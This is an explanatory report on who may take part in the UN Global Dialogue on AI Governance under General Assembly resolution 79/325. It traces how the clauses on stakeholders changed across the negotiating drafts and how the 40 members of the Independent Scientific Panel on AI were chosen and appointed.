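# Who may take part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: the participation rules of General Assembly resolution 79/325

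## What the resolution says about who may take part

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly United Nations meeting of up to two days where governments discuss artificial intelligence with stakeholders. The UN uses "stakeholders" to mean participants other than governments and UN bodies, namely civil society, companies, academia and the technical community. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. It also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) through that resolution. The Panel's 40 experts assess existing research and report to the Dialogue. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the Dialogue as the first universal forum with an Assembly mandate in which governments and stakeholders can deliberate together on AI governance.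 The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

The resolution's full text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has twelve paragraphs on four pages. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote.

General Assembly resolutions are strong statements of what the international community thinks, but apart from decisions on the UN's own budget, they are not legally enforceable, as the children's rights network CRIN explains. Within the UN, the Assembly can set up a body, convene a meeting and give work to the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff. The wording of resolution 79/325 reflects this difference. The Assembly "establishes" the Dialogue, "decides" to convene it every year and "requests" support from the Secretary-General, but it only "encourages" companies and foundations to help pay. It cannot make an AI company send anyone to Geneva.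 A stakeholder's "right" under the resolution is therefore limited, since an organisation can cite the text if someone tries to keep it out but cannot legally enforce it.

UN diplomats call the rules on how a meeting works and who takes part in it "modalities". States had settled very few of these for the Dialogue when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. Paragraph 56 of the Compact, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, contains the original commitment to hold a Dialogue "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders" in the margins of existing UN conferences. States left the rest to a later negotiation. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reports that the President of the General Assembly chose the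 ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead it. The negotiators kept the phrase about relevant stakeholders word for word, and it remains the main rule on admission.

### How stakeholders usually enter UN processes

The oldest route is consultative status. Article 71 of the UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) to consult non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and the current rules are in ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996). Under these rules, consultation is more limited than the participation without a vote granted to non-member states. Organisations with broad interests and a large membership can obtain general status, specialised ones can obtain special status, and others can be placed on a list called the Roster. A committee of states examines each application, and ECOSOC decides. UN-Habitat's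 *Recent cases on stakeholder engagement in United Nations Conferences* (2024) lists seven decisions between 2016 and 2023 in which ECOSOC granted status against the committee's recommendation.

Under the 1996 rules, an NGO with consultative status can obtain seats at public Assembly meetings on economic and social matters, and UN conferences "as a rule" accredit it on request. It may address a conference briefly if the chair and the body concerned agree, but it has no negotiating role. The criteria for status suit associations and hardly fit a company that develops AI models. ECOSOC asks for a democratically adopted constitution, accountability to members, and income mainly from members or affiliates, or a satisfactory explanation if the income comes mainly from elsewhere.

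Organisations without status need special accreditation for each event. According to the UN Non-Governmental Liaison Service's *Our Services*, member states provide this opportunity through a resolution, so the wording of each resolution determines who can apply. The applicant sends proof of legal status, a letter from its head and a report on its recent activities. The liaison service checks the papers and passes the eligible names to the office of the Assembly's President. It accredited 1,950 civil society organisations during the Assembly's 2023–24 session, according to its *NGLS Highlights*.

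The President's office then circulates the list to all member states "on a non-objection basis", according to UN guidance. In the basic form of this no-objection procedure, one state can strike a name from the list, which is why the human rights organisation ISHR has called it "severely flawed". An objection is not always final. For the Summit of the Future, the 2024 meeting that adopted the Compact, states had five days to object, but the Assembly kept the final decision. UN-Habitat records that a member state then proposed an amendment that led to the reinstatement of the organisations other states had struck out.

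The rules for the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security, provide no such way around a state's objection. States agreed them in July 2025, about six weeks before adopting resolution 79/325, in a working group's final report, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The Assembly later endorsed the rules, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Thirteen clauses deal only with stakeholders. NGOs with consultative status inform the secretariat that they wish to attend. Other stakeholders apply and go through the no-objection procedure. A state that objects must tell the chair but need not give a reason. The chair then consults for up to three months and may propose admitting the organisation only if there is consensus, so the objecting state can block that step too.

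Accreditation lasts for a five-year cycle. Accredited organisations can attend the plenary sessions, speak in sessions set aside for stakeholders, and speak after states if time and the chair allow. Under the clauses, their role is "strictly consultative", they must remain "apolitical", and only states may negotiate and make decisions.

In EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union regretted that states had used the veto in the first round of applications to object to 43 of the 70 organisations that applied, including its own Institute for Security Studies. A single state raised a large majority of the objections and gave no rationale, according to Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). A smaller proportion of applicants was rejected in the working group that preceded the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's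 *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* counted 54 successful applicants out of 86. At the July 2026 stakeholder session, the chair had 14 accredited organisations on the speakers' list and allowed each four minutes, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

### The Dialogue's rules, paragraph by paragraph

Resolution 79/325 contains nothing like those thirteen clauses. Paragraph 4 establishes the Dialogue with the Compact's phrase, "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", and describes it as a platform for "open, transparent and inclusive discussions". It lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights, and open-source software. The preamble excludes military AI, so an organisation that works only on autonomous weapons would struggle to show that it is relevant.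 Apart from subject matter, the resolution sets no test of relevance. Still, a Dialogue held among governments alone would plainly contradict paragraph 4.

Paragraph 5 calls for a "multi-stakeholder" plenary, but only governments have a segment of their own, the "high-level governmental segment". The format also includes the Panel's presentation of its yearly report and discussions on particular themes. Speaking time is also short. If all 193 member states spoke for three minutes each, they would use almost ten of the roughly twelve hours in two UN working days.

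Under paragraph 6, the Assembly's President was to chair a "multi-stakeholder informal meeting" in New York in September 2025 to launch the Dialogue. The first full session would be held alongside the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026, and the second alongside a UN forum on science and technology in New York in 2027. The paragraph does not specify whether a pass for the neighbouring event also gives access to the Dialogue. UN premises also have their own access rules. Inter Press Service (2025) reported a UN warning that, during the week of the launch, an NGO pass alone would not give access and visitors would also need a ticket for the particular event.

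Under paragraph 7, the President appoints two Co-Chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They identify the main topics and draft the summary, with no duty to consult stakeholders on either task. States do not negotiate the summary, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* says this reduces its political weight. The lack of negotiation helps stakeholders somewhat, since no government can insist on deleting a point that a company or NGO has made, but the Co-Chairs have no obligation to include such points.

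Paragraph 8 draws the clearest line between states and other stakeholders. It requires the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" on priority areas for AI governance, wording that replaced a negotiated declaration in an earlier draft. The Co-Chairs must take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and "contributions from other stakeholders", but only states agree on the understandings. These understandings are the only text in the process on which the resolution requires states to seek agreement. They feed into a review of the Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates to September 2027.

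Under paragraphs 10 and 11, the Secretary-General must provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates". States, companies, foundations and other donors may make voluntary contributions, including for the travel of participants from developing countries. As Camelli and de Mooij (2026) point out in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the process gets no new money from the UN's regular budget and so relies on these contributions. A small NGO in Nairobi or La Paz is therefore eligible to take part but has no guaranteed funding to travel. AI companies may also help fund a forum that discusses how to govern them, though donors' contributions must be public.

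Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the Panel during the 2027 review. The wording does not make clear what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. Stakeholders have no role in either case.

The table sets the six stages beside the rules of the Global Mechanism.

| Stage | Resolution 79/325 | What stakeholders have | Global Mechanism on cyber security |
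|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | Dialogue involves "all relevant stakeholders" (paras 4, 5) | Invitation to the group, not to any one organisation | Notice from NGOs with consultative status; no-objection procedure for others |
| Speaking | Multi-stakeholder plenary and thematic discussions (para 5) | Invitation by implication | Right of accredited organisations to speak in dedicated sessions |
| Setting topics | Co-Chairs choose (para 7) | Nothing | No decision-making role; informal meetings with the chair |
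| Writing the summary | Co-Chairs draft (para 7) | Nothing | No drafting role; written inputs go on the website |
| Agreeing the common understandings | States agree; Co-Chairs consider contributions (para 8) | Invitation to contribute, no part in agreeing | Only states negotiate and decide |
| Deciding on renewal | Assembly may decide (para 12) | Nothing | States decide; accredited organisations may attend review conferences |

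### What the silence means

Resolution 79/325 therefore gives stakeholders no rights at any stage. It lacks the provisions that would have created them: a definition of "relevant stakeholders", an accreditation procedure, guaranteed speaking time, and reserved seats. The Global Mechanism's rules cannot fill the gap, because under their last clause they set no precedent for other UN processes. The 1996 rules on NGOs, under which UN conferences should normally accredit NGOs with consultative status, cannot fill it either, because they work through a conference's preparatory committee and the Dialogue has none.

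Even so, stakeholders should be glad that some clauses are missing. The text contains no state veto, which looks like a substantial benefit after the 43 objections in the cyber process, especially for organisations that criticise governments. Companies and universities also benefit because the resolution gives NGOs with consultative status no priority over them. The resolution also does not require participants to be apolitical.

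Because the resolution sets no criteria, the decision about who gets in falls in practice to the Co-Chairs and the UN staff who run registration. They can be generous one year and strict the next, and an organisation they turn away has no published grounds to challenge and no procedure for challenging the decision. Global Partners Digital advises civil society groups not to assume that taking part in one session guarantees a place at later ones. In the Global Mechanism, by contrast, accreditation holds for the rest of the five-year cycle. A state that dislikes an organisation cannot file a formal objection, but it can still press the organisers in conversation, which may leave less of a record than an objection would.

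States could have expressly invited stakeholders to speak without giving member states a veto over who takes part. They had done so five months earlier, in the rules for the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development that began in 2003. Those rules, the UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the overall review by the General Assembly* (2025), also passed without a vote. The draft instructs the Assembly's President to invite representatives of all relevant stakeholders to speak at the final meeting, in consultation with member states, and to hold informal consultations with stakeholders beforehand. The invitation takes only two sentences, and the draft has no objection clause. Governments still negotiate the outcome, as they do under paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325, and neither text defines "relevant".

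## How the wording on the Dialogue changed in negotiation

States negotiated resolution 79/325 in New York between January and August 2025. The co-facilitators, Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, led the talks, listened to delegations and wrote each draft. They began with an outline called the elements paper, then wrote a first full text (the "zero draft") and five revisions (rev1 to rev5). Some provisions, such as a duty to consult stakeholders on the Co-Chairs' summary, appeared in one of these drafts but not in the final resolution.

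### When stakeholders could comment

The first of two stakeholder sessions took place online on 18 February. According to the co-facilitators' invitation (United Nations, 2025), representatives of any organisation or company, and individuals speaking for themselves, could speak for three minutes each. At that rate, the three-hour session had room for at most 60 speakers. One guiding question was how governments and "all relevant stakeholders" should be involved in the Dialogue. The co-facilitators drew on this session and two consultations among states to write the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February.

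The second session was on 2 April, two weeks after the zero draft and one day after states first discussed it. The United Nations' official calendar, *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), lists it as an "information session", though stakeholders also gave their views there. After that, only states met, for four more readings of the zero draft, three of rev1 and a consultation on rev2. Stakeholders therefore had no session on any of the revisions, which was where the clauses about stakeholders changed most. They could only read the published versions and lobby governments.

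### What each side wanted

The Group of 77 (2025), the UN's main bloc of developing countries, negotiated together with China. On 19 February it asked for a Dialogue with two tracks. In one track, governments would lead discussions on regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, while academia, industry and civil society would take part in "technical and ethical discussions" in the other. The co-facilitators proposed "connected" tracks in the elements paper as a compromise. On 14 March the Group of 77 rejected the word "connected", arguing that governments and stakeholders have different roles and responsibilities and that governments should lead on policy. It also wanted the Dialogue to produce concrete results, such as policy recommendations or shared governance frameworks. Few of the Group's members are home to a leading AI company, so they would probably have more influence over a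 text agreed between governments than in an open discussion where the companies are the experts.

The European Union wanted the opposite emphasis. Denmark, speaking for the EU when the Assembly adopted the resolution, said that the Dialogue's "multi-stakeholder nature" had been a priority since the beginning, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025).

Seven civil society organisations and three individual experts objected to the zero draft in a joint letter of 4 April, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). They complained that the draft gave civil society no structured role and no guarantee of meaningful participation, making only "ambiguous references" to relevant stakeholders. It also made no provision for resources, they said, and without them existing imbalances of power would grow. The zero draft placed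 the first Dialogue in New York in September 2025, but the signatories asked for a safer and more inclusive venue such as Geneva, citing the geopolitical situation and the risks that civil society from the "Global Majority" (the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) would face. They also did not want states to use the Dialogue to regulate AI through "intergovernmental negotiated outcomes", because this would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN.

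Two business groups also commented on the zero draft. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) objected to describing the Dialogue as an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform" because the phrase could suggest separate discussions for states and everyone else. It supported non-binding outcomes so that participants could exchange experience "instead of becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, asked that states and stakeholders have an "equal opportunity to participate", without being separated from each other.

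Business and civil society wanted much the same thing from the Dialogue. The ICC and the joint letter both objected to pairing "intergovernmental" with "multi-stakeholder" and opposed a negotiated text. All three submissions asked that the Dialogue build on existing forums. They differed more over the Panel, where the letter asked for safeguards against "corporate capture" and the business groups wanted experts from industry.

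### How the four clauses changed

The table tracks the clauses on openness, format, agreed text and travel support. The rev1 entries come from *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary published by CADE, a project that follows digital policy.

| Draft | Who takes part | What "multi-stakeholder" describes | Text for states to agree | Whose participation donors should support |
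|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | "Open to all Member States and relevant stakeholders" | The platform, and one of two connected tracks | None; "non-binding outputs" | Developing countries, through "active measures" |
| Zero draft, 19 March | "Open to all Member States, observers and relevant stakeholders" | The platform, alongside "intergovernmental" | None | Representatives of developing countries |
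| Rev1, 15 May (summary) | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | The thematic discussions | General Assembly declaration | Not in the summary |
| Rev2, 4 June | "Involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders" | The plenary and the launch event | Chapter in the Compact's review | Representatives and stakeholders of developing countries |
| Rev3, 24 June | Same | Same | General Assembly resolution | Same, with public disclosure of contributions |
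| Rev4, 17 July | Same | Same | Declaration open to stakeholders' endorsement | Same |
| Adopted text, 26 August | Same | Same | Common understandings, taking stakeholders' contributions into account | Same |

The change from "open to" to "involving" weakened the rule on admission. Under the zero draft, an organisation could have argued that the Dialogue was open to it and that the organisers needed a reason to turn it away. Under "involving", the organisers can invite only a selection of stakeholders. The loss is modest, though, because the zero draft did not define "relevant" either. The later drafts also adopted a change the ICC had requested, replacing "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform" with the Compact's phrase about governments and all relevant stakeholders. But the ICC had also welcomed the Dialogue's openness to all states and stakeholders, and the sentence that guaranteed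 this was removed.

The clause on format moved away from the Group of 77's separate tracks. The zero draft had a plenary with a segment for heads of state and government, followed by thematic discussions, and did not describe any of these as multistakeholder. According to CADE's summary, rev1 made the thematic discussions "multistakeholder" and gave the plenary only a governmental segment. From rev2 on, the draft provided for a "multi-stakeholder plenary meeting" that included a governmental segment, the Panel's presentation of its report and "thematic discussions".

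This sentence can be read as making the thematic discussions part of the plenary, in which case they are multi-stakeholder too, or as listing them separately, in which case they lost the multi-stakeholder label they had in rev1. The general rule that the Dialogue involves all relevant stakeholders covers them either way.

States changed the clause on an agreed text in every revision. The zero draft required only a summary by the Co-Chairs. Under rev1, before each Dialogue in New York, the Co-Chairs would hold informal consultations on a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt. In rev2, the co-facilitators replaced this with a "substantive chapter on AI governance" in the 2027 review of the Compact, which would take into account the summaries and discussions of the first two Dialogues.

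The Group of 77 and China then said they could not support rev2, as Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported on 17 June. One week later, the co-facilitators issued rev3, which moved back towards the Group's wish for a concrete outcome. Under rev3, the President of the UN General Assembly would appoint new co-facilitators to lead consultations on a full resolution on AI governance, which states would adopt before the review. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that this proposal proved contentious.

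Rev4 of the draft General Assembly resolution was a compromise in which states would negotiate a declaration on priority areas that would be "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders". The co-facilitators hoped it would be the final draft. On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent it to all delegations under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as accepted unless a state objects before a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. At least one state presumably objected, because the files accompanying the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) include a rev5 dated 1 August.

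The adopted text replaced "negotiations" on a declaration with "consultations" on common understandings, and gave the task to the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue instead of the facilitators of the Compact's review. It also dropped the chance for stakeholders to endorse the result, but required the Co-Chairs to take their contributions into account. This is probably better for stakeholders, because they can contribute while the text is still open to change, whereas they could only have accepted or declined a finished declaration. Endorsement would, however, have shown publicly which companies accepted the declaration, and campaigners could have held them to it.

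Support for stakeholders' travel improved during the negotiations, and later drafts kept the improvement. The zero draft encouraged donors to help "representatives of developing countries", which a donor could easily read as diplomats. By rev2 the clause covered "representatives and stakeholders of developing countries" and explicitly mentioned travel support. Rev3 added that contributions must be public, which went further than the Group of 77's request in March that funding arrangements be fully transparent to member states. Donors were still only encouraged to contribute, so the joint letter's concern about resources remained largely unanswered.

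The signatories also got part of what they wanted on location. Rev2 set the first full Dialogue for Geneva in 2026, with only a launch event in New York in September 2025. But it placed the 2027 Dialogue in New York, and rev3 introduced a regular alternation between the two cities (Digital Watch, *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). The Group of 77 had argued against moving an annual Dialogue every year, saying this could make it harder for developing countries to participate.

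### Was rev2 a "clear regression"?

Global Partners Digital, which had signed the joint letter, called rev2 a "clear regression" from rev1. It objected partly to a more state-centred way of appointing the Panel. It also argued that rev2 reduced stakeholder engagement in the Dialogue "to a single plenary segment", whereas rev1 had offered a fully multi-stakeholder meeting.

The wording does not support this description. Rev2 reserved only the governmental segment for a particular group, and it called the surrounding plenary multi-stakeholder for the first time. Rev1 had applied that label only to the thematic discussions, if CADE's summary is accurate. Global Partners Digital has a point if the thematic discussions are separate from the plenary, but even then the label moved from those discussions to the plenary rather than disappearing.

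Rev2 removed two duties of the Co-Chairs that involved stakeholders, and later drafts did not restore them. Global Partners Digital mentioned neither change. Rev1 had required the Co-Chairs to draft their summary "in consultation with member states and relevant stakeholders" and to pass on to the Panel any relevant suggestions from participants, a duty that was already in the zero draft. Removing the duty to pass on suggestions was a clear loss for stakeholders, because it would have given them a way to influence what the Panel studies. Removing the duty to consult is less clearly a loss, because governments would also have been entitled to comment on the summary and could have pressed for the removal of criticism.

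Other changes in rev2 benefited stakeholders. The launch event in New York became explicitly multi-stakeholder, and the clause on travel support now covered stakeholders. Rev2 also removed the "Plenary on AI", a General Assembly body that rev1 would have created and that would have decided when and where each Dialogue met. It dropped the General Assembly declaration, the kind of outcome that the joint letter had opposed, but states would still have negotiated the chapter that replaced it.

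"Clear regression" is therefore too strong a description of the changes to the Dialogue. Stakeholders lost influence over what happens after the meeting but gained a firmer claim to take part in the main session. Global Partners Digital's warning against "purely state negotiated outcomes" was better founded, since rev3 brought back a resolution one week later.

### The adoption on 26 August 2025

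Just before the General Assembly acted on the draft, the UN Secretariat told delegations that the costs it could already estimate were $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year afterwards. These figures excluded participants' travel, which the Secretariat assumed voluntary contributions would cover. No delegation requested a vote when the presiding officer asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the draft.

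Nine delegations then explained their positions. Costa Rica, speaking for both co-facilitators, described the Dialogue as a platform where member states and stakeholders would exchange views. Argentina dissociated itself from the resolution, as it had from the Compact. The EU joined the consensus but was "not entirely satisfied with the final text" and said the process had been tougher than expected. The Group of 77 also joined but recalled that it had wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and a strong intergovernmental framework.

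The United States objected to paragraph 8, arguing that states did not need to agree on common understandings and that doing so was inconsistent with keeping the Dialogue a place for "open and frank discussions". The ICC had made nearly the same argument in the spring. But the United States formally dissociated itself only from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, so its objection did not affect the consultations that paragraph 8 requires.

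Iran gave the narrowest reading of the stakeholders' role. It regretted that the resolution contained neither a negotiated outcome every two years nor fellowships for developing countries, both of which the Group of 77 had requested. It then argued that stakeholders' participation must remain "supportive, complementary" and within their mandates, and that paragraphs 5, 6 and 8 were subject to the prerogatives of member states and the Assembly's rules of procedure. Those paragraphs provide for the multi-stakeholder plenary, the launch event and stakeholders' contributions to the common understandings. The statement does not change the resolution's text, and no other delegation at the meeting interpreted those paragraphs the same way. But a government that wants to limit stakeholders at a later Dialogue can cite it, and because the resolution does not define their role, opponents will have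 no definition to cite in reply.

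## How the scientific panel's members were chosen

The first three paragraphs of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 set out who can apply to join the Panel, the selection criteria, who decides and what candidates must declare. States left these matters out of the rules for the Dialogue. Only individuals, not organisations, can hold a seat on the Panel. Members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", which means that a scientist who works for Microsoft does not represent Microsoft on the Panel.

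### The rule and its limits

The Secretary-General opens a public call for candidates with published criteria, then recommends 40 people. The General Assembly appoints them. The criteria are outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. The Secretary-General must also take into account candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

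Only governments' nominations are entitled to "due consideration", which does not oblige the Secretary-General to pick a government's candidate. A company or NGO can urge someone to apply and write a letter of support, but the Secretary-General is free to ignore the letter.

Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest as part of their nomination, and must keep doing so if appointed. The resolution does not specify who checks these disclosures, whether the public may see them, or what should happen when a member has a conflict.

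### How stakeholders lost their place in the rule

The zero draft of March 2025 proposed two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to it. For the Expert Committee, the Secretary-General would invite nominations from member states, "relevant stakeholders" and a recognised international network of AI experts, according to the text the ICC reproduced in its comments. Of the drafts in the table below, only this one expressly mentions stakeholders as nominators.

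| Draft | Who chooses the members | Whose nominations count | Disclosure of interests | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Secretary-General (20 experts); General Assembly (40 advisers) | States, stakeholders and an expert network, for the 20 experts | Required | Advisers' seats split equally among regions |
| Rev1 (summary) | Independent Appointment Committee | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
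| Rev2 | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's "closed list" | "Member States and other nominations" | Encouraged | None |
| Rev3 | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Same as rev2 | Required | Two per nationality; no UN staff |
| Rev4 | Same as rev3 | No mention | Required | Two per affiliation; no UN staff |
| Adopted text | Same as rev3 | Member states | Required | Two per nationality or affiliation; no UN staff |

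Rev1 merged the two committees into a single Panel of 40 and had an Independent Appointment Committee choose its members. According to CADE's summary, states would nominate and elect ten members of the committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. The summary mentions no seats for stakeholders. Global Partners Digital still welcomed the committee as an important improvement and, after rev2 removed it, asked states to reinstate "a broader role for stakeholders" in the selection. Rev1's committee would have guarded against politics by keeping the final choice out of the General Assembly's hands, but the zero draft was the version that had given stakeholders a role of their own.

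Rev2 of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* restored part of that role with the words "other nominations". The phrase was vague, but it meant the text covered candidates from universities and NGOs as well as those from governments. Rev3 kept the phrase. Rev4 dropped the whole clause on nominations, including the special mention of governments, so all applicants would have been treated equally. The adopted text brought the clause back, but only for nominations by states.

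Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments' role in nominating experts was contentious throughout. Oweke recalls that the group wanted governments to be more involved, while the countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. The clause's return was therefore probably a concession to developing countries. Stakeholders gained nothing from it, but any qualified person could still apply through the open call without a nomination.

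### Company scientists or independent experts?

The ICC argued that the panel should include company scientists because many AI breakthroughs come from the private sector, and a "multidisciplinary" panel needs people who take part in that work. It also asked for an open, multi-stakeholder nomination process and equitable representation of all sectors in the working groups. Civil society groups feared corporate capture, and Global Partners Digital also warned against a selection led purely by states.

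The adopted rule is closer to what business wanted. It does not bar company employees, and it limits each company to two seats but sets no limit for the industry as a whole. Employees of 20 companies could fill the Panel, although the other criteria make this very unlikely.

A University of Oxford response to the zero draft, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), would have kept people with a stake in the evidence from judging it. It proposed an expert committee of 15 to 20 people, excluding anyone who currently works for a government or company or earns significant consultancy fees from one. Former employees could serve.

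Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council instead. The councils would meet at least three times a year, comment on the working draft of the annual report and, if all their members agreed, add footnotes to it. Each working group could also include up to three specialists with ties to industry or civil society. States would have the most power. A council of 40 governments would approve the experts and the final report, and could change the report's wording by a two-thirds majority.

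States adopted none of these bodies. A council of its own would have given civil society a valuable standing channel to the Panel, which it now lacks. However, governments could have rewritten findings that embarrassed them, which would have been a serious drawback. Morse and colleagues accepted this risk because they expected governments to take more notice of a report that governments had approved.

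### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants filled in an online form in English and emailed a CV of up to three pages. The call covered technical AI research, applications in fields such as health and climate, and work on ethics, rights and governance. Panel members are not paid.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and 40 were chosen, or about one in 65. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Neither page gives the number of government nominees among the 40, so it is hard to judge how much "due consideration" mattered.

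The count below uses the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*. Each member appears once, under the first current post in the biography. The exception is Andrei Neznamov of Russia, who appears under companies because he is a managing director at Sberbank, though his biography lists a research institute first.

- Universities: 26 members
- Companies: 7, from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, Sberbank, Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS
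- State-backed research bodies: 3, from Australia, China and Singapore
- Civil society and media: 2, Bilal Mateen of the health non-profit PATH and Maria Ressa, co-founder of the news site Rappler
- No employer in the biography: 2

No member works mainly for a government ministry or a human rights advocacy group, though some of the academics work on rights, such as Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online. Counting members by their main posts also understates links with business, because several of the professors have founded companies. Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay free of the technology industry's influence when four members work mainly for large US technology companies.

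The unpaid workload may partly explain why few members come from civil society. Before the first report, most members attended two or three meetings a week, according to the Panel's Co-Chairs. A university or large company can spare someone for that much work more easily than a small NGO can.

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men, of 37 nationalities. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the maximum for any nationality. The limit does not apply to where members work. Six have their main post at a US university, including four who come from Iran, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal.

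### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN's press summary of the meeting. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The United States called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. This objection was much broader than the one it made in August 2025. The summary contains no US complaint about an individual member or about how the Secretary-General chose the list.

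Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Neznamov, the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions and a possible conflict of interest. Its representative said that Neznamov managed a leading state-owned bank, but his UN biography describes a narrower job, managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank. A state can remove one name under the no-objection procedure, but Ukraine could not do so because the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Voting this way protects candidates from a single hostile government, but a well-founded objection to one person has little effect.

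### Are the disclosures and procedures public?

The Panel had not published its members' declarations of interest when it released its Preliminary Report in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found that the report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations by individual members. They objected that outsiders had to take the Panel's independence on trust, but did not treat this as evidence of capture.

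Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Resolution 79/325 requires neither a public database nor a review committee. In September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Publishing the declarations and the amounts and terms of donations would have made such ties easier to check.

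The resolution also left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure. On the day of the vote, the United Kingdom urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they agreed. The Panel's Co-Chairs, Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described some of these arrangements to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members update their disclosures continually. Before publication, each member could sign off on the report or have a disagreement recorded at the end of it, and no member had a veto.

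At the same meeting, the United Kingdom asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, but neither Co-Chair answered that part of the question. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published explanation of how the Panel weighs evidence, chooses priorities and decides when it has a consensus. Members had agreed on at least some procedures, but outsiders had to piece them together from spoken remarks.

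### How outsiders can reach the Panel

The Panel may set up working groups and "consult informally with external experts". It has seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to human rights and child safety, and Panel members chose which to join. The zero draft would have let the Expert Committee invite outside experts to engage directly with the groups. The adopted text mentions outsiders only in connection with informal consultation. It gives them no way to apply and doesn't require the Panel to consult anyone. The UN has explained how stakeholders can engage only by restating the provisions on working groups and informal consultation, and it promises further information on its website.

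In June, Bengio said that the Panel might set up a mechanism to consult experts and stakeholders, but gave no details when the United Kingdom asked for them. Such consultation is in tension with the Panel's safeguards. Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel strictly limits access to its meetings and documents to prevent interference. These limits keep out company lobbyists, but also groups with useful evidence, such as a disability rights group.

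Outsiders can also influence the Panel through published research, because its task is to synthesise existing work. This favours those who can afford to produce research. Tucker and colleagues observed that the Preliminary Report's claims about what AI can do relied heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to them. Companies can therefore influence the Panel's findings without having a scientist on it.

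The third route is the Dialogue. The negotiators removed the duty to pass participants' suggestions on to the Panel, so a good question raised there need not lead to anything.

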